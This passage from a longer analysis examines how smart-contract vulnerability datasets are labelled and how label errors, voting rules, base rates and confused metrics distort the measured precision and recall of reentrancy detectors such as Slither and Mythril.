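| Unchecked call | 42 | 3 |
| Denial of service through a failed call | 30 | 0 |
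| Weak randomness | 25 | 13 |
| Transaction-order dependence | 8 | 4 |
| Locked ether | 4 | 2 |
| Total | 458 | 35 |

The paper's text gives 182 conflicts for reentrancy, but the entries in its table add up to 349, and only 349 is consistent with the total of 458.

A conflict involves at least two judgments, and one may be correct when the other is an error, so the 35 errors could account for roughly 70 of the 458 judgments. For weak randomness, 13 errors among 25 judgments are enough to explain nearly all the conflicts. Errors explain very few of the conflicts over reentrancy and unchecked calls, most of which come from differing definitions.

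ZEUS and eThor supply 329 of the 349 conflicting reentrancy judgments. *eThor* (Schneidewind, Grishchenko and colleagues, 2020) relabelled the ZEUS contracts by hand because other researchers had questioned the ZEUS tool's reliability. But it also applied a stricter property, which classifies as unsafe some contracts that the SWC registry treats as fixed. The ZEUS tool is more permissive. According to *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2021), it classifies any contract without an explicit `call` as safe, although a contract can hand control to another in other ways.

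*Smart Learning to Find Dumb Contracts* (Abdelaziz and Hobor, 2023) examined 583 contracts labelled by both teams and found that 21 were reentrant under the ZEUS labels and 184 under the eThor labels. The ZEUS tool reported 20 of those 184, a recall of 11%. Yet Di Angelo and Salzer found only three errors in the ZEUS reentrancy judgments and none in eThor's, so each set of labels is mostly correct by its own standard. Abdelaziz and Hobor left these contracts out of their main comparison because they couldn't use them to compare tools fairly.

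### A random check of 80 labels

Looking for conflicts cannot reveal an error that two collections share, or an error in the 90% of labels without an overlap. Di Angelo and Salzer therefore drew 80 judgments at random from the merged collection and checked them by hand. They give no total, but the errors they list by collection and type of flaw add up to 11.

| Collection | Checked | Wrong | Type of flaw in the wrong labels |
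|---|---|---|---|
| ContractFuzzer | 37 | 4 | Unsafe use of another contract's code |
| ZEUS | 18 | 4 | Integer overflow |
| CodeSmells | 14 | 2 | Locked ether |
| NPChecker | 4 | 1 | Unchecked call |
| Doublade | 4 | 0 | |
| SmartBugs curated | 3 | 0 | |
| Total | 80 | 11 | |

That is an error rate of 14%, with a 95% interval of roughly 8% to 23%. The interval assumes that every judgment had the same chance of being sampled, which looks unlikely. ContractFuzzer accounts for 2% of the cleaned judgments but 46% of the sample, while none of eThor's 702 judgments were sampled. Weighting each collection's error rate by its number of comparable judgments raises the estimate for these six collections to about 18%. This estimate is also uncertain because it depends mostly on 18 judgments from ZEUS and 14 from CodeSmells.

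The errors are also concentrated in a few types of flaw. Four of the six overflow labels from ZEUS were wrong, as were four of ContractFuzzer's 11 labels for unsafe use of another contract's code. Only three of the other 63 labels were wrong. None of the ten reentrancy labels was wrong, but ten is too few to rule out an error rate of 20% or more. A single error rate for the merged collection is therefore a poor guide to how reliable the labels are for a particular type of flaw.

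### The ZEUS labels, rechecked in 2026

ZEUS has had the most thorough recheck. Kalra, Goel and colleagues (2018) introduced the tool in *ZEUS* and reported checking its results on 1,524 contracts for seven types of flaw. When Salzano and colleagues built their own collection, they found source code for 538 of these contracts and read all of it. Whenever a reader disagreed with the original label, a second person reviewed the case.

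Of the 538 contracts, 231 had been labelled safe, but the readers judged 49 of these, or 21%, to be vulnerable. The paper's breakdown by category adds up to only 47: 29 unchecked calls, 14 arithmetic flaws, three cases of time manipulation and one access-control flaw. Its final totals imply that the readers cleared 45 of the 307 contracts labelled unsafe. In all, they reversed the overall verdict on 94 of the 538 contracts, or 17%.

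Some of the reversals correct plain errors. One contract was labelled as having an unchecked payment. That label is wrong under any definition of an unchecked call, because the code tests whether the payment succeeded and restores the recipient's recorded balance if it failed.

The example that Salzano and colleagues give of a missed vulnerability is harder to judge:

```solidity
function flush() onlyowner {
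    owner.send(this.balance);   // the result of send is ignored
}
```

The function sends the contract's whole balance to its owner, and `onlyowner` prevents anyone else from calling it. If the payment fails, `send` returns `false` and the program continues. Salzano and colleagues call the function unsafe because it ignores that result, and they cite earlier catalogues that list the pattern as a flaw.

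It is hard to see how anyone could exploit this function. An outsider cannot call it, and a failed payment leaves the money in the contract, where the owner can try again. The function doesn't record the payment as made, so its records can't become wrong. The standard repair, which cancels the transaction if the payment fails, would also leave the money in the contract, although the owner would be more likely to notice the failure.

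The right label depends on which published definition the labeller adopts:

- Kalra and colleagues define a correct contract as one that follows safe programming practices. Ignoring the result of a payment is poor practice, so their "safe" label looks like an error by their own general standard.
- *A Fly in the Ointment* (2022) adopts a definition from an Ethereum proposal, under which a vulnerability is one or more weaknesses that lead "directly or indirectly" to an undesirable state. A payment that fails unnoticed might qualify.
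- Bobadilla, Jin and Monperrus (2025), in *Do Automated Fixes Truly Mitigate Smart Contract Exploits?*, require an exploit that someone can run against the contract. The function has no obvious one.
- *V2E* (2026) separates detecting a flaw from validating it, which typically means checking that an attacker could trigger it on a blockchain and profit from it. The function would probably fail that test.

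The detailed rule behind the ZEUS labels might settle the matter, but Kalra and colleagues did not publish it. Abdelaziz and Hobor asked them in May 2023 how they had assigned the labels, but had received no answer when their own extended paper was published in June.

The function has a weakness, so the ZEUS label is wrong if the collection is meant to record weaknesses, but defensible if it is meant to record vulnerabilities. Salzano and colleagues print only one of the 29 unchecked calls, and others may be more dangerous. But if all 29 resembled this one and each was its contract's only flaw, 20 of the 231 "safe" labels would still be wrong by the second standard, or 9% instead of 21%.

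The same dispute affects SmartBugs curated, whose labels Salzano and colleagues confirmed. Bobadilla and colleagues tried to attack the same contracts, of which they count 143, and wrote 91 working exploits, leaving at least 52 contracts without one. A tool that reported only exploitable flaws could miss many of the labels in this collection and still be working as intended, although a failure to write an exploit doesn't prove that none exists.

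Di Angelo and Salzer found that the people who build these collections do not agree on whether to label exploitable flaws or potential ones. They also point out that whether a contract is flawed can depend on its purpose. A contract that gives ether to anyone who asks has a serious flaw if it is a wallet but works as intended if it is a faucet.

### Labels made by tool vote

Salzano and colleagues estimate that reading each contract took about five minutes. At that rate, one person would need about 3,800 hours to read the 45,622 contracts that Yashavant, Kumar and Karkare (2022) started with in *SCRAWLD*. They wanted a large labelled set of contracts in actual use, because the existing sets had fewer than a thousand labelled contracts, many of them artificial. A single tool raises too many false alarms to serve as a source of labels, so they used a vote among five tools.

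The ScrawlD collection covers 6,780 contracts. It labels a line of code with a flaw if at least half of the tools that can detect that flaw report it there. Di Angelo and Salzer raise three objections to labels made this way.

Most tools search for code patterns, whether or not anyone could exploit them. If several tools flag the same harmless pattern, the vote turns their false alarms into a positive label. The owner-only payment above could easily be mislabelled this way.

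Related tools can also make the same mistake and outvote a tool that is right. ScrawlD labels an arithmetic flaw if at least two of the four tools that check for it report it. Two of the four are Oyente and its extension Osiris, so a mistake they share can become a label even if neither of the other two reports the flaw.

A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose each tool wrongly flags 20% of the harmless lines that resemble a certain flaw.

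| Voting rule | Share of these harmless lines labelled as flawed |
|---|---|
| One tool alone | 20% |
| Two votes out of three, independent tools | 10% |
| Two votes out of four, independent tools | 18% |
| Two votes out of four, with two tools that always agree | 23% |
| One vote out of two, independent tools | 36% |

For reentrancy, ScrawlD requires votes from two of three tools, which would halve the errors if the tools were independent. For arithmetic flaws, the error rate would be between 18% and 23% because Oyente and Osiris often, but not always, agree, so voting would help little or not at all. For locked ether and transaction-order dependence, ScrawlD has only two tools and requires one vote, so every report from either tool becomes a label. On these assumptions, that is worse than using one tool.

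The last objection is that tools may use the same name for slightly different flaws, so their votes may not mean the same thing. Requiring reports to match by line makes agreement even rarer. No denial-of-service report in ScrawlD received enough votes, although three of the tools look for such flaws. The collection therefore treats all 6,780 contracts as free of them, and any tool that finds a real one is marked as raising a false alarm.

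Voting can also hide disagreement that hand labels would reveal. Di Angelo and Salzer describe another collection, AutoMESC, whose makers combined five existing data sets, including ScrawlD, and replaced the original labels with a vote among seven tools. The makers reported no inconsistencies, but a vote gives one answer for each contract and flaw, so conflicts between the original labels could no longer appear.

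Yashavant and colleagues acknowledge that their method fails when most of the tools are wrong, and they planned to add more tools and manual checks. A set like this can still help find contracts worth reading, but it is weak as ground truth, for the same reason that agreement between two tools was a poor guide in the large SmartBugs set.

### How wrong labels change a score

If 140 of 1,000 hypothetical labels are wrong, the same 14% rate as in the random check, a perfect tool scores 86% accuracy. A tool that repeats every label scores 100%, although its real accuracy is 86%.

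A tool can outscore a perfect tool by repeating only some of the labelling errors. If it repeats 70 of the 140 and is right about everything else, it scores 93%, seven points more than the perfect tool.

The damage to recall can be much greater, because when flaws are rare even a small share of errors among the sound contracts produces many false labels. Let *p* be the base rate and *e* the share of labels that are wrong, and assume that errors are equally likely on flawed and sound contracts. The perfect tool's measured scores are then:

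- precision = 1 − *e*
- recall = *p*(1 − *e*) / [*p*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *p*)*e*]

If 200 of the 1,000 contracts are flawed, the labels correctly mark 172 of them and wrongly mark 112 sound ones. The perfect tool flags the 200 flawed contracts, so its precision is 172/200, or 0.86, and its recall is 172/284, or 0.61. Lower base rates reduce its recall further:

| Share of contracts with the flaw | Perfect tool's measured precision | Perfect tool's measured recall |
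|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| 20% | 0.86 | 0.61 |
| 5% | 0.86 | 0.24 |

If label errors are unrelated to the tools' mistakes, they lower the scores of good tools but usually leave the ranking intact. With a label error rate of *e*, a tool with a true accuracy of *a* has an expected score of *e* + *a*(1 − 2*e*). At 14% label error, tools with true accuracies of 95% and 85% would score about 82% and 75%, which narrows the gap between them from ten points to seven.

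Errors that labels and tools share are more serious because they can reverse a ranking. The risk is highest for voted labels and for collections that began with one tool's output. Yashavant and colleagues suggest using ScrawlD both to evaluate tools and to train machine-learning detectors. A detector trained on part of the collection and tested on the rest would score higher for learning the false alarms that Oyente and Osiris share. It could then outrank a more accurate detector, which would lose points for avoiding them.

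## False alarms when 21,212 reentrancy warnings were checked by hand

Researchers can label contracts by having people read every one that a tool flags, instead of letting the tools vote. Zheng and colleagues did this for reentrancy on an unusually large scale. They ran five tools on 139,424 distinct Ethereum contracts, and 50 trained people examined the 21,212 that at least one tool had flagged. The reviewers judged only 34 of these, or one in 624, to be reentrant.

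Such tools look far better in a smaller test from 2026, where 85% of Slither's reports were correct. About half of the 185 contracts in that test were reentrant. The two results are compatible, because the share of reports that are correct depends heavily on how common the flaw is among the contracts tested.

### The five tools and their warnings

Zheng and colleagues collected 230,548 contracts with public source code from Etherscan in October 2021 and removed duplicates with identical bytecode. They wanted tools that name the suspicious function, so they chose Oyente, Mythril, two versions of Securify, the fuzzer Smartian, and Sailfish, which looks for ways to leave a contract's records inconsistent. Each tool had two minutes per contract.

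| Tool | Contracts analysed | Contracts flagged | Judged reentrant | Precision | Share of the 34 found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythril | 81,346 | 15,500 | 26 | 0.17% | 76% |
| Securify2 | 20,375 | 2,492 | 3 | 0.12% | 9% |
| Securify | 62,639 | 2,387 | 15 | 0.63% | 44% |
| Sailfish | 65,806 | 2,289 | 19 | 0.83% | 56% |
| Oyente | 56,939 | 513 | 25 | 4.9% | 74% |
| Smartian | 100,245 | 22 | 7 | 31.8% | 21% |
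| At least one tool | 123,215 | 21,212 | 34 | 0.16% | 100% |

Mythril flagged 73% of the 21,212 contracts (the paper's text gives 78%), so the overall precision mostly reflects Mythril's precision. Oyente found almost as many of the 34 reentrant contracts as Mythril did, with a thirtieth of the warnings, but it could analyse very few contracts written in Solidity 0.5 or later.

Some of the false alarms may come from how the researchers classified the tools' warnings. They counted two types of Mythril warning as reentrancy, including "External Call To User-Supplied Address". A call to an address the user chooses is only one of the conditions for a reentrancy attack. They also counted Securify2's "Benign Reentrancy" category.

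### How the readers checked the contracts

The tools flagged 31,720 functions in the 21,212 contracts. Zheng and colleagues invited 95 undergraduate and master's students to share the reading, and 59 accepted. Two doctoral students with experience in contract security taught them two patterns of real reentrancy and five common kinds of false alarm. After two more weeks of study, the students labelled 15 test contracts, five of which were reentrant. The 48 who made no mistakes went on to the main task.

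These students worked in 24 pairs without knowing who their partners were. Each pair received about 884 contracts, and a website showed them the marked functions one at a time. In 20,626 contracts, neither student in the pair found a reentrant function. In 97 contracts, both students found one, and in the other 489, only one student did.

The doctoral students then reviewed a random sample of 377 of the 20,626 contracts that neither earlier reviewer had marked, and agreed that none was reentrant. They also reviewed the 97 contracts that both earlier reviewers had marked, and rejected the finding in 83, so they reread all 586 contracts that at least one earlier reviewer had marked. They disagreed with each other on 15, settled those by discussion, and arrived at the final 34 reentrant contracts.

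The students had all scored perfectly on a test where a third of the contracts were reentrant. In the main task, real cases were hundreds of times rarer, and most of the contracts the students marked as reentrant were not. When almost no contracts are reentrant, even reviewers who rarely misjudge a sound contract will produce mostly false alarms.

The review of 377 contracts found no reentrant ones, but at 95% confidence a sample of that size rules out only rates above about 0.8%, or about 160 of the 20,626 contracts. The students could therefore have overlooked several times as many reentrant contracts as the 34 the study found. Even so, fewer than 1% of the flagged contracts would be reentrant, so the main result would stand. Another version of the paper by Zheng and colleagues gives 31 instead of 34, and later corrections raised the number to 46, according to Yashavant and colleagues.

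### Why the warnings were wrong

The doctoral students worked out the causes of 392 false alarms. They chose 377 at random and added all 15 from Smartian, which a random sample would probably have missed.

| Why the contract is safe | False alarms (of 392) |
|---|---|
| Only the owner or another approved caller can run the function | 178 |
| Nothing in the contract changes after the outside call | 117 |
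| Stored data changes, but an attacker gains nothing | 44 |
| No outsider can call the function at all | 33 |
| The call goes to a fixed address that an attacker cannot replace | 32 |
| The function only passes on money that the caller has just sent | 12 |
| The payment uses `send` or `transfer`, which leave too little computation for an attack | 10 |
| A lock stops a second call until the first has finished | 6 |

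The counts add up to 432 because some false alarms have more than one cause.

In many of these cases, the evidence that the contract is safe is outside the suspicious lines. For instance, the restriction to the owner is usually a modifier, a short piece of code that a programmer writes once and attaches to many functions. A tool that examines only the payment and the lines after it will miss the restriction. The second most common cause includes simple queries, such as a function that reads someone's balance from a token contract. The other contract could call back in, but that would not affect anything.

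The sample mostly reflects Mythril's mistakes, because Mythril raised most of the alarms. Securify's false alarms had a different main cause: 25 of those in the sample concerned functions that no outsider can call, about twice as many as for any other cause.

In the 44 cases where an attacker gains nothing, the function still has the risky pattern, so the warnings would be correct if the labels recorded weaknesses. If the random sample is representative, about 2,400 of the 21,178 false alarms are like this. Counting them as correct would raise the tools' combined precision from 0.16% to about 11%. When exploitable flaws are this rare, a small change in the definition of a correct warning can affect the results more than any difference between the tools.

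### What the pooled labels can measure

Zheng and colleagues' labels are pooled from five tools' warnings, so they measure each tool's precision well but its recall only relative to what those tools found. Mythril found 26 of the 34 known cases (76%), but nobody read the 118,212 contracts that no tool flagged, including 16,209 that no tool managed to analyse. If one in a thousand of these unflagged contracts were reentrant, there would be 118 more cases, and Mythril's recall would be 26/152, or 17%. The study does not estimate how many flaws all five tools missed.

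The pool also limits which kinds of reentrancy can appear in the labels. All 34 cases involve `call.value()`, an older form of the payment command in the `withdraw` function shown earlier. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the tools can detect only this kind, but they acknowledge that the readers might have missed kinds they had not learned about. In that case, the tools would detect more kinds than the labels show.

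To test the tools on flaws from outside the pool, the researchers used eight reentrancy attacks on Ethereum projects between April 2020 and April 2022, which together caused about $58 million in losses. The tools found no reentrancy in any of the attacked contracts. Three of the attacks exploited the way projects handled certain types of token, and another exploited an error in a lending function. The other four combined reentrancy with a flash loan, which lets someone borrow a large sum without collateral if they repay it within the same transaction. Two professional audit teams had also missed the flaw in the contract of one victim, Akropolis.

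Eight attacks are too few for a precise estimate, since a tool that misses all eight could still have a true recall of up to about 37%. The sample is also unfavourable to the tools, because developers may have already fixed the flaws that common tools detect. A larger test is now possible with *Dataset and Reproducibility for Reentrancy Redux*, a 2025 collection from the University of British Columbia that lists 74 real reentrancy attacks from 2016 to 2024 on Ethereum and compatible blockchains.

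The researchers also ran the 34 known cases through the checker built into Remix, a free contract editor. It warned about 20 of them, one more than Sailfish and six fewer than Mythril. But the researchers did not count Remix's false alarms on the other contracts, so the result does not show whether Remix is a better tool.

Precision was much higher in another study that pooled warnings from several tools. Yashavant and colleagues also asked students to check functions that at least one of five tools had flagged, and an expert reviewed the answers. They judged 245 of 746 functions (33%) to be reentrant, about 200 times the share in Zheng and colleagues' study. Mythril and Sailfish were the only tools used in both studies, which may explain part of the gap, but the choice of contracts probably matters more. Yashavant and colleagues picked 469 contracts to get a mix of simple and complex functions,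 while Zheng and colleagues took every distinct contract they could collect.

### Slither on a balanced set

*Where Do Smart Contract Security Analyzers Fall Short?* (Abdelaziz, Alsaghir and Ali, 2026) introduces ScBench, a benchmark of 653 real contracts from audit reports and earlier collections. It covers three types of flaw and includes both flawed and safe contracts, so that false alarms and missed flaws can be measured directly. For reentrancy, it has 95 flawed contracts and 90 safe ones.

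The researchers started from the labels in their sources and inspected the code themselves. For reentrancy, they looked for functions that send money with `call` before updating stored data, then searched each contract's transactions for signs of an attack. Many tools look for the same pattern, which may have helped their results.

The table below gives the number of contracts each tool flagged, calculated from the published error rates, and the resulting precision and recall. The last column gives the recall printed in the paper.

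| Tool | Reentrant contracts found (of 95) | Safe contracts flagged (of 90) | Precision | Recall | Printed recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slither | 94 | 16 | 85% | 99% | 90.8% |
| ConFuzzius | 93 | 8 | 92% | 98% | 94.6% |
| Oyente | 92 | 24 | 79% | 97% | 85.4% |
| Osiris | 92 | 26 | 78% | 97% | 84.3% |
| Mythril | 19 | 6 | 76% | 20% | 55.7% |
| DLVA | 2 | 11 | 15% | 2% | 43.8% |

Slither missed 1.1% of the reentrant contracts and falsely flagged 17.8% of the safe ones. To see what these rates would mean elsewhere, let *r* be the recall, *f* the false-positive rate and *p* the base rate. Then:

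- precision = *rp* / [*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*)]

Zheng and colleagues' set of 139,424 contracts contains 34 known reentrancy cases, a base rate of 0.024%. A tool with Slither's rates would find nearly all 34, but it would also flag 17.8% of the other 139,390 contracts, or about 24,800. Its precision would be about 0.14%.

| Share of contracts that are reentrant | Precision with Slither's error rates |
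|---|---|
| 51% (ScBench) | 85% |
| 10% | 38% |
| 1% | 5.3% |
| 0.1% | 0.55% |
| 0.024% (34 in 139,424) | 0.14% |

The tool is equally good in every row. For half of its warnings to be correct at the lowest base rate, it could falsely flag only about one safe contract in 4,100. Of the tools in Zheng and colleagues' study, only Smartian raised so few false alarms, and it missed 27 of the 34 known cases.

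The 0.14% precision is a projection, because Zheng and colleagues did not use Slither. The base rate is a lower bound, because some unflagged contracts may also be reentrant. But even with ten times as many reentrant contracts, the precision would be about 1.3%.

A bigger uncertainty is whether the error rates from ScBench hold for ordinary contracts. Both studies tested Oyente and Mythril. Oyente falsely flagged 27% of the safe contracts in ScBench but 0.9% of those it analysed in the study by Zheng and colleagues. Mythril's rate went the other way, from 7% in ScBench to 19% in the larger set. The studies had different time limits and may have used different tool versions or counted different warnings. The safe contracts in ScBench may also be unusual because, as in SmartBugs curated, every contract had to have at least one of the flaws under study.

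If Slither's false-positive rate fell as sharply as Oyente's did, its precision at the lowest base rate would be about 4%, which is 30 times the projected precision but still far below 85%.

By the narrow definition that Sendner and colleagues used for their hand labels, at least 452 of 13,773 contracts (3.3%) were reentrant. As a rough estimate, Slither would have a precision of about 16% at that base rate if its error rates were the same as on ScBench. Sendner and colleagues measured 22%, so the base rate seems to explain most of the drop from 85%.

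Neither base rate necessarily applies to unfinished code. Zheng and colleagues studied deployed contracts, whose developers had already had a chance to remove flaws, so reentrancy may be more common in drafts.

Benchmark designers may also choose the balance of positive and negative examples for practical reasons. *TxBench* (2026), which tests tools that detect attacks in blockchain transactions, includes two legitimate transactions for every attack to keep data collection within free usage limits. A tool's precision on TxBench applies only where a third of the transactions are attacks.

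### When recall includes the safe contracts

Mythril's reported recall in ScBench is 55.7%, but it flagged only 19 of the 95 reentrant contracts, a recall of 20%. The reported figure matches an average of the recalls for reentrant and safe contracts, weighted by the number of contracts in each class. Mythril left 84 of the 90 safe contracts unflagged, a recall of 93% for that class, so the weighted average is (19 + 84) / 185, or 55.7%.

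Weighted recall always equals accuracy, so it is just as misleading when most contracts are sound. Its name also invites confusion, because "recall" usually means the share of vulnerable contracts that a detector finds. DLVA, a machine-learning detector, has a reported recall of 43.8%, although it found only two of the 95 reentrant contracts. On Zheng and colleagues' contracts, a program that never flagged anything would have a weighted recall of 99.98%.

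The published precision and F1 scores are averages of the same kind. DLVA's published F1 is 31.2%, but its F1 for detecting reentrancy is under 4%. Averaging also makes good tools look worse at finding flaws. Slither's recall, for example, falls from 99% to 90.8%. Readers can recover the ordinary measures because Abdelaziz and colleagues also publish the share of flawed contracts each tool missed and the share of safe contracts it flagged.

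### Counting reports, contracts or functions

The term "false positive rate" causes similar confusion. Zheng and colleagues report a false positive rate of more than 99.8%, meaning that this share of the flagged contracts was sound. The term usually means the share of all sound contracts that were flagged, which for the five tools together is 21,178 of 123,181, or 17%. This is almost the same as Slither's 17.8% in ScBench, but a reader who saw only the published rates would think the tools that Zheng and colleagues tested were far worse.

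*V2E* also uses "false positive rate" to mean the share of reports that are wrong. Its experts judged 192 of Slither's 229 reports to be false, a rate of 83.8%. The figure also reflects the strict definition described earlier, which requires a profitable attack.

A false-positive rate can be meaningless if it mixes units. In *Enhancing Reliability of Symbolic Execution Tools for Smart Contract Analysis*, Ahmad, Ali and colleagues (2026) ran Mythril on 40 contracts that a benchmark lists as clean and counted 102 false alarms. These are flagged functions, sorted by type of warning, and one contract can have many. Dividing 102 by 40 gives 2.55 alarms per contract, which cannot be a false-positive rate because it is greater than 1. The alarms might come from all 40 contracts or only a few, so this figure cannot be compared with the 7% of safe contracts that Mythril flagged in ScBench.

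The researchers then added rules to Mythril that suppress likely false alarms, and the total number of false alarms fell from 102 to 51. That saves a reader work, but it does not show that Mythril now flags fewer clean contracts, because a contract could lose most of its false alarms and still have one left. False alarms about integer arithmetic rose from 34 to 50.

Ahmad and colleagues also report that the rules raised Mythril's precision from 8.5% to 48.1%, but they calculated this only on 100 contracts with known flaws. Including the alarms on the 40 clean contracts lowers the two figures to 4.9% and 16.7%. The improvement is still large, but precision with the rules is only about a third of the reported figure. It would probably be lower still on deployed contracts, where flaws are rarer.

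### What practitioners do about false alarms

Abdelaziz and colleagues also surveyed 150 people who develop, test, study or audit smart contracts. About 71% said that a high false-positive rate reduces their confidence in a tool. The same share said this of outdated tools, and 65% said it of a lack of explanations. A third gave false alarms as their main reason for ignoring warnings, while 19% gave unclear explanations and 12% gave lack of time. The survey also found that 35% never ignore a warning.

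Most respondents (73%) trust the tools only partly and often review serious findings by hand. How long it takes to find a real case this way depends on a tool's precision, because developers review only the contracts it flags. In Zheng and colleagues' study, they would have to read 624 flagged contracts on average to find one real case. At five minutes per contract, as Salzano and colleagues estimated, this would take 52 hours. Using only Oyente's warnings, it would take less than two hours, but Oyente missed nine of the 34 known cases.

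The respondents may not be typical of the profession. The researchers recruited them through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and relied partly on what they said about their own work. The researchers kept 150 of the 347 completed responses after checking for inconsistent answers and signs of automated replies.

A survey like this also reveals more about false alarms than about missed flaws, because users discover false alarms when they investigate warnings but may never learn about a flaw the tool didn't report. Mythril was the second most popular tool among respondents, 51% of whom had used it, even though it missed 76 of the 95 reentrant contracts in ScBench.

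## Reentrancy tools retested under a single definition

Slither's F1 for reentrancy doubled when Sendner and colleagues changed the definition behind their labels, although its reports stayed the same. A 2026 study tried to remove this source of variation. The researchers wrote one definition, relabelled contracts from earlier collections to fit it, and tested 12 analysers, ten machine-learning models and nine language models. They used the Aggregated Benchmark, which has 432 real contracts, and the Reentrancy Scenarios Dataset, which has 143 small contracts they wrote to isolate one form of the flaw at a time. They ran most of the analysers with the framework that di Angelo, Durieux and colleagues describe in *SmartBugs 2.0* (2023), which gives 19 tools a common interface.

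A single definition makes the labels consistent, but each tool still follows its own rules, so a tool can score lower for doing what its developers intended.

### What each tool counts as reentrancy

Most analysers look for a call to an outside contract followed by some change, but they differ in which calls and changes count. Mythril's documentation lists two reentrancy modules, one that warns about calls to external contracts and one that looks for a change to stored data after such a call. Slither's rule is narrower. According to a GitHub discussion of one of its false alarms, Slither reports a function if it reads a variable before an external call and writes to the same variable afterwards, and an outsider could call back into the contract.

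Foundry, a toolkit for developing Ethereum contracts, has a check with the same name as Slither's, `reentrancy-eth`, but it deliberately reports less. Foundry's *ETH reentrancy through uncapped calls* limits the check to payments made with `call` that put no fixed cap on gas, the unit in which Ethereum measures computation. DeepSource's *Possible reentrancy vulnerabilities. Avoid state changes after transfer* reproduces Solhint's rule, which does not check whether the function read the variable earlier.

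| Check | Outside calls that count | What must come after the call |
|---|---|---|
| Mythril, external calls | Calls to external contracts | Nothing |
| Mythril, state change | Calls to external contracts | A change to stored data |
| Slither | External calls that allow a call back in | A write to a variable read before the call |
| Foundry, `reentrancy-eth` | Payments by `call` with no gas cap | A write to a variable read before the call |
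| Solhint | Transfers | A change to stored data |

The 2026 definition conflicts with some of these rules because it treats payments made with `send` and `transfer`, which pass on only 2,300 gas, as always safe. Under that definition, a tool that follows Solhint's rule exactly would raise a false alarm on these payments. The warning has some basis, since an Ethereum upgrade can change which operations 2,300 gas covers. Foundry once had a check for such payments too, but its page *Reentrancy through fixed-gas ETH transfers* now remains only so that old links work.

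Another difference is that the 2026 definition ignores events, which are entries a contract writes to a log for outside programs to read. Foundry's *Reentrancy Events* describes a low-severity check for events that come after an outside call, because the log may then show them in a misleading order.

The largest practical difference may concern functions that only a contract's owner can run. Yashavant and colleagues treat these as safe, so they call one reentrancy label in SmartBugs curated an error. The 2026 researchers argue that an owner check controls who can start the function but does not prevent reentrancy. If the owner pays an outsider, the outsider's contract can call a different public function before the owner's contract updates its records. Only a lock shared by all the public functions prevents this. Restrictions on the caller were the most common reason for false alarms in the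 hand check of 21,212 contracts, so many labels could depend on whether owner-only functions count as safe.

### The labelling procedure

The researchers label a contract in three steps:

1. Unfold the code. Replace each call to one of the contract's own functions with the body of that function, and do the same for modifiers and inherited code, so that everything an outsider can trigger is in one piece.
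2. Look for an outside call followed by a change to stored data. If there is none, the contract is safe. Otherwise it is a candidate.
3. Compare two outcomes. Let *σₙ* be the contract's state after *n* nested calls in one transaction, and *σ′ₙ* its state after *n* separate transactions. The state consists of the stored variables and the contract's ether. The contract is reentrant if and only if *σₙ* ≠ *σ′ₙ*.

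In the third step, an error counts as a state, so the contract is safe if both versions end in an error after the same number of calls.

The function below is the earlier `withdraw` example with the payment moved into a helper.

```solidity
function withdraw() public {
    uint owed = balances[msg.sender];
    pay(owed);
    balances[msg.sender] = 0;
}

function pay(uint amount) private {
    (bool paid, ) = msg.sender.call{value: amount}("");
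    require(paid);
}
```

Unfolding puts the body of `pay` inside `withdraw`. The payment then comes before the change to `balances`, so the contract is a candidate. Suppose again that the caller has deposited 1 ether and other people have deposited 9. Two separate withdrawals pay 1 ether and then nothing, which leaves 9 in the contract. Two nested withdrawals both read the balance of 1 before either resets it, so they pay 2 ether and leave 8. The contract is reentrant because these outcomes differ.

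This test can label a contract reentrant even when there is no working exploit. If the last line of `withdraw` were `balances[msg.sender] -= owed`, the second subtraction after two nested calls would take the balance below zero. Solidity 0.8 would by default cancel the whole transaction, and the thief would get nothing. Two separate calls would both succeed, however, so the outcomes would differ and the third step would label the contract reentrant.

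The procedure also seems to contradict the researchers' simplest example, a function that checks the caller's balance against the requested amount, pays it, and then subtracts it from the balance. In Solidity 0.8, two nested withdrawals of the full balance end in an error, but so do two separate ones, because the second fails the balance check. Under the third step, the function therefore looks safe unless the programmer has turned off Solidity's arithmetic check, yet the researchers describe it as open to attack. People following the same written procedure could still label the same code differently.

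### Labels that changed

The contracts labelled reentrant came from three earlier collections, including Zheng and colleagues' set and the largest, di Angelo and Salzer's consolidated ground truth. There were 358 distinct contracts, but only 145 compiled. The researchers moved 28 of these, or 19%, to the safe group. Some of the 28 may have been labelled correctly under the definition used in their original collection.

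The supposedly safe contracts all came from the 73,434 contracts in Zheng and colleagues' set that compiled. The researchers kept those that at least four of five tools had classified as safe, then used text searches to find code that tends to cause analyser errors, such as modifiers and inherited functions. Of the 291 contracts in this sample, five (1.7%) were reentrant.

That rate can't validly be extended to all 73,434 contracts, which would give about 1,260 overlooked cases. Choosing confusing code probably raised the error rate, while requiring four tools to find nothing may have lowered it, and the net effect is unknown. The definition is also broader than the patterns Zheng and colleagues taught their readers. The five cases show only that the "safe" labels include some contracts that are reentrant under this definition.

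The paper's totals do not quite match. The changes described in the text give 122 reentrant and 314 safe contracts, 436 in total, while the table of the data set lists 120 and 312, 432 in total. The table also starts with 287 supposedly safe contracts instead of 291. A difference of four contracts would change any score by about a point at most. The table of small test contracts adds up to 150, half of them reentrant, but the paper gives the total as 143.

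### Rankings on real and test contracts

| Analyser | F1, real contracts | F1, test contracts | Failed runs, real | Failed runs, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slither | 0.92 | 0.76 | 0% | 0% |
| Oyente+ | 0.83 | 0.45 | 0% | 0% |
| CCC | 0.76 | 0.36 | 25% | 0% |
| ConFuzzius | 0.75 | 0.59 | 16% | 13% |
| Conkas | 0.72 | – | 18% | 100% |
| Securify | 0.65 | – | 26% | 100% |
| Mythril | 0.61 | 0.67 | 7% | 0% |
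| Sailfish | 0.58 | – | 0% | 100% |
| Vandal | 0.58 | 0.34 | 69% | 78% |
| Solhint | 0.51 | 0.38 | 1% | 0% |
| sFuzz | 0.36 | – | 45% | 100% |
| Aderyn | – | 0.70 | 100% | 0% |

Slither leads on both sets, but the order below it changes. Oyente+, an updated version of Oyente, falls from second on the real contracts to fifth on the test contracts, while Mythril rises from seventh to third. Aderyn comes second on the test contracts but could not process any of the real ones.

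Much of this comes from the version of Solidity. The test contracts use version 0.8, which four of the older tools cannot read. Aderyn, by contrast, supports only newer versions. Oyente+ runs on the test contracts but doesn't support some features introduced since 0.8, and its recall drops from 0.75 to 0.32.

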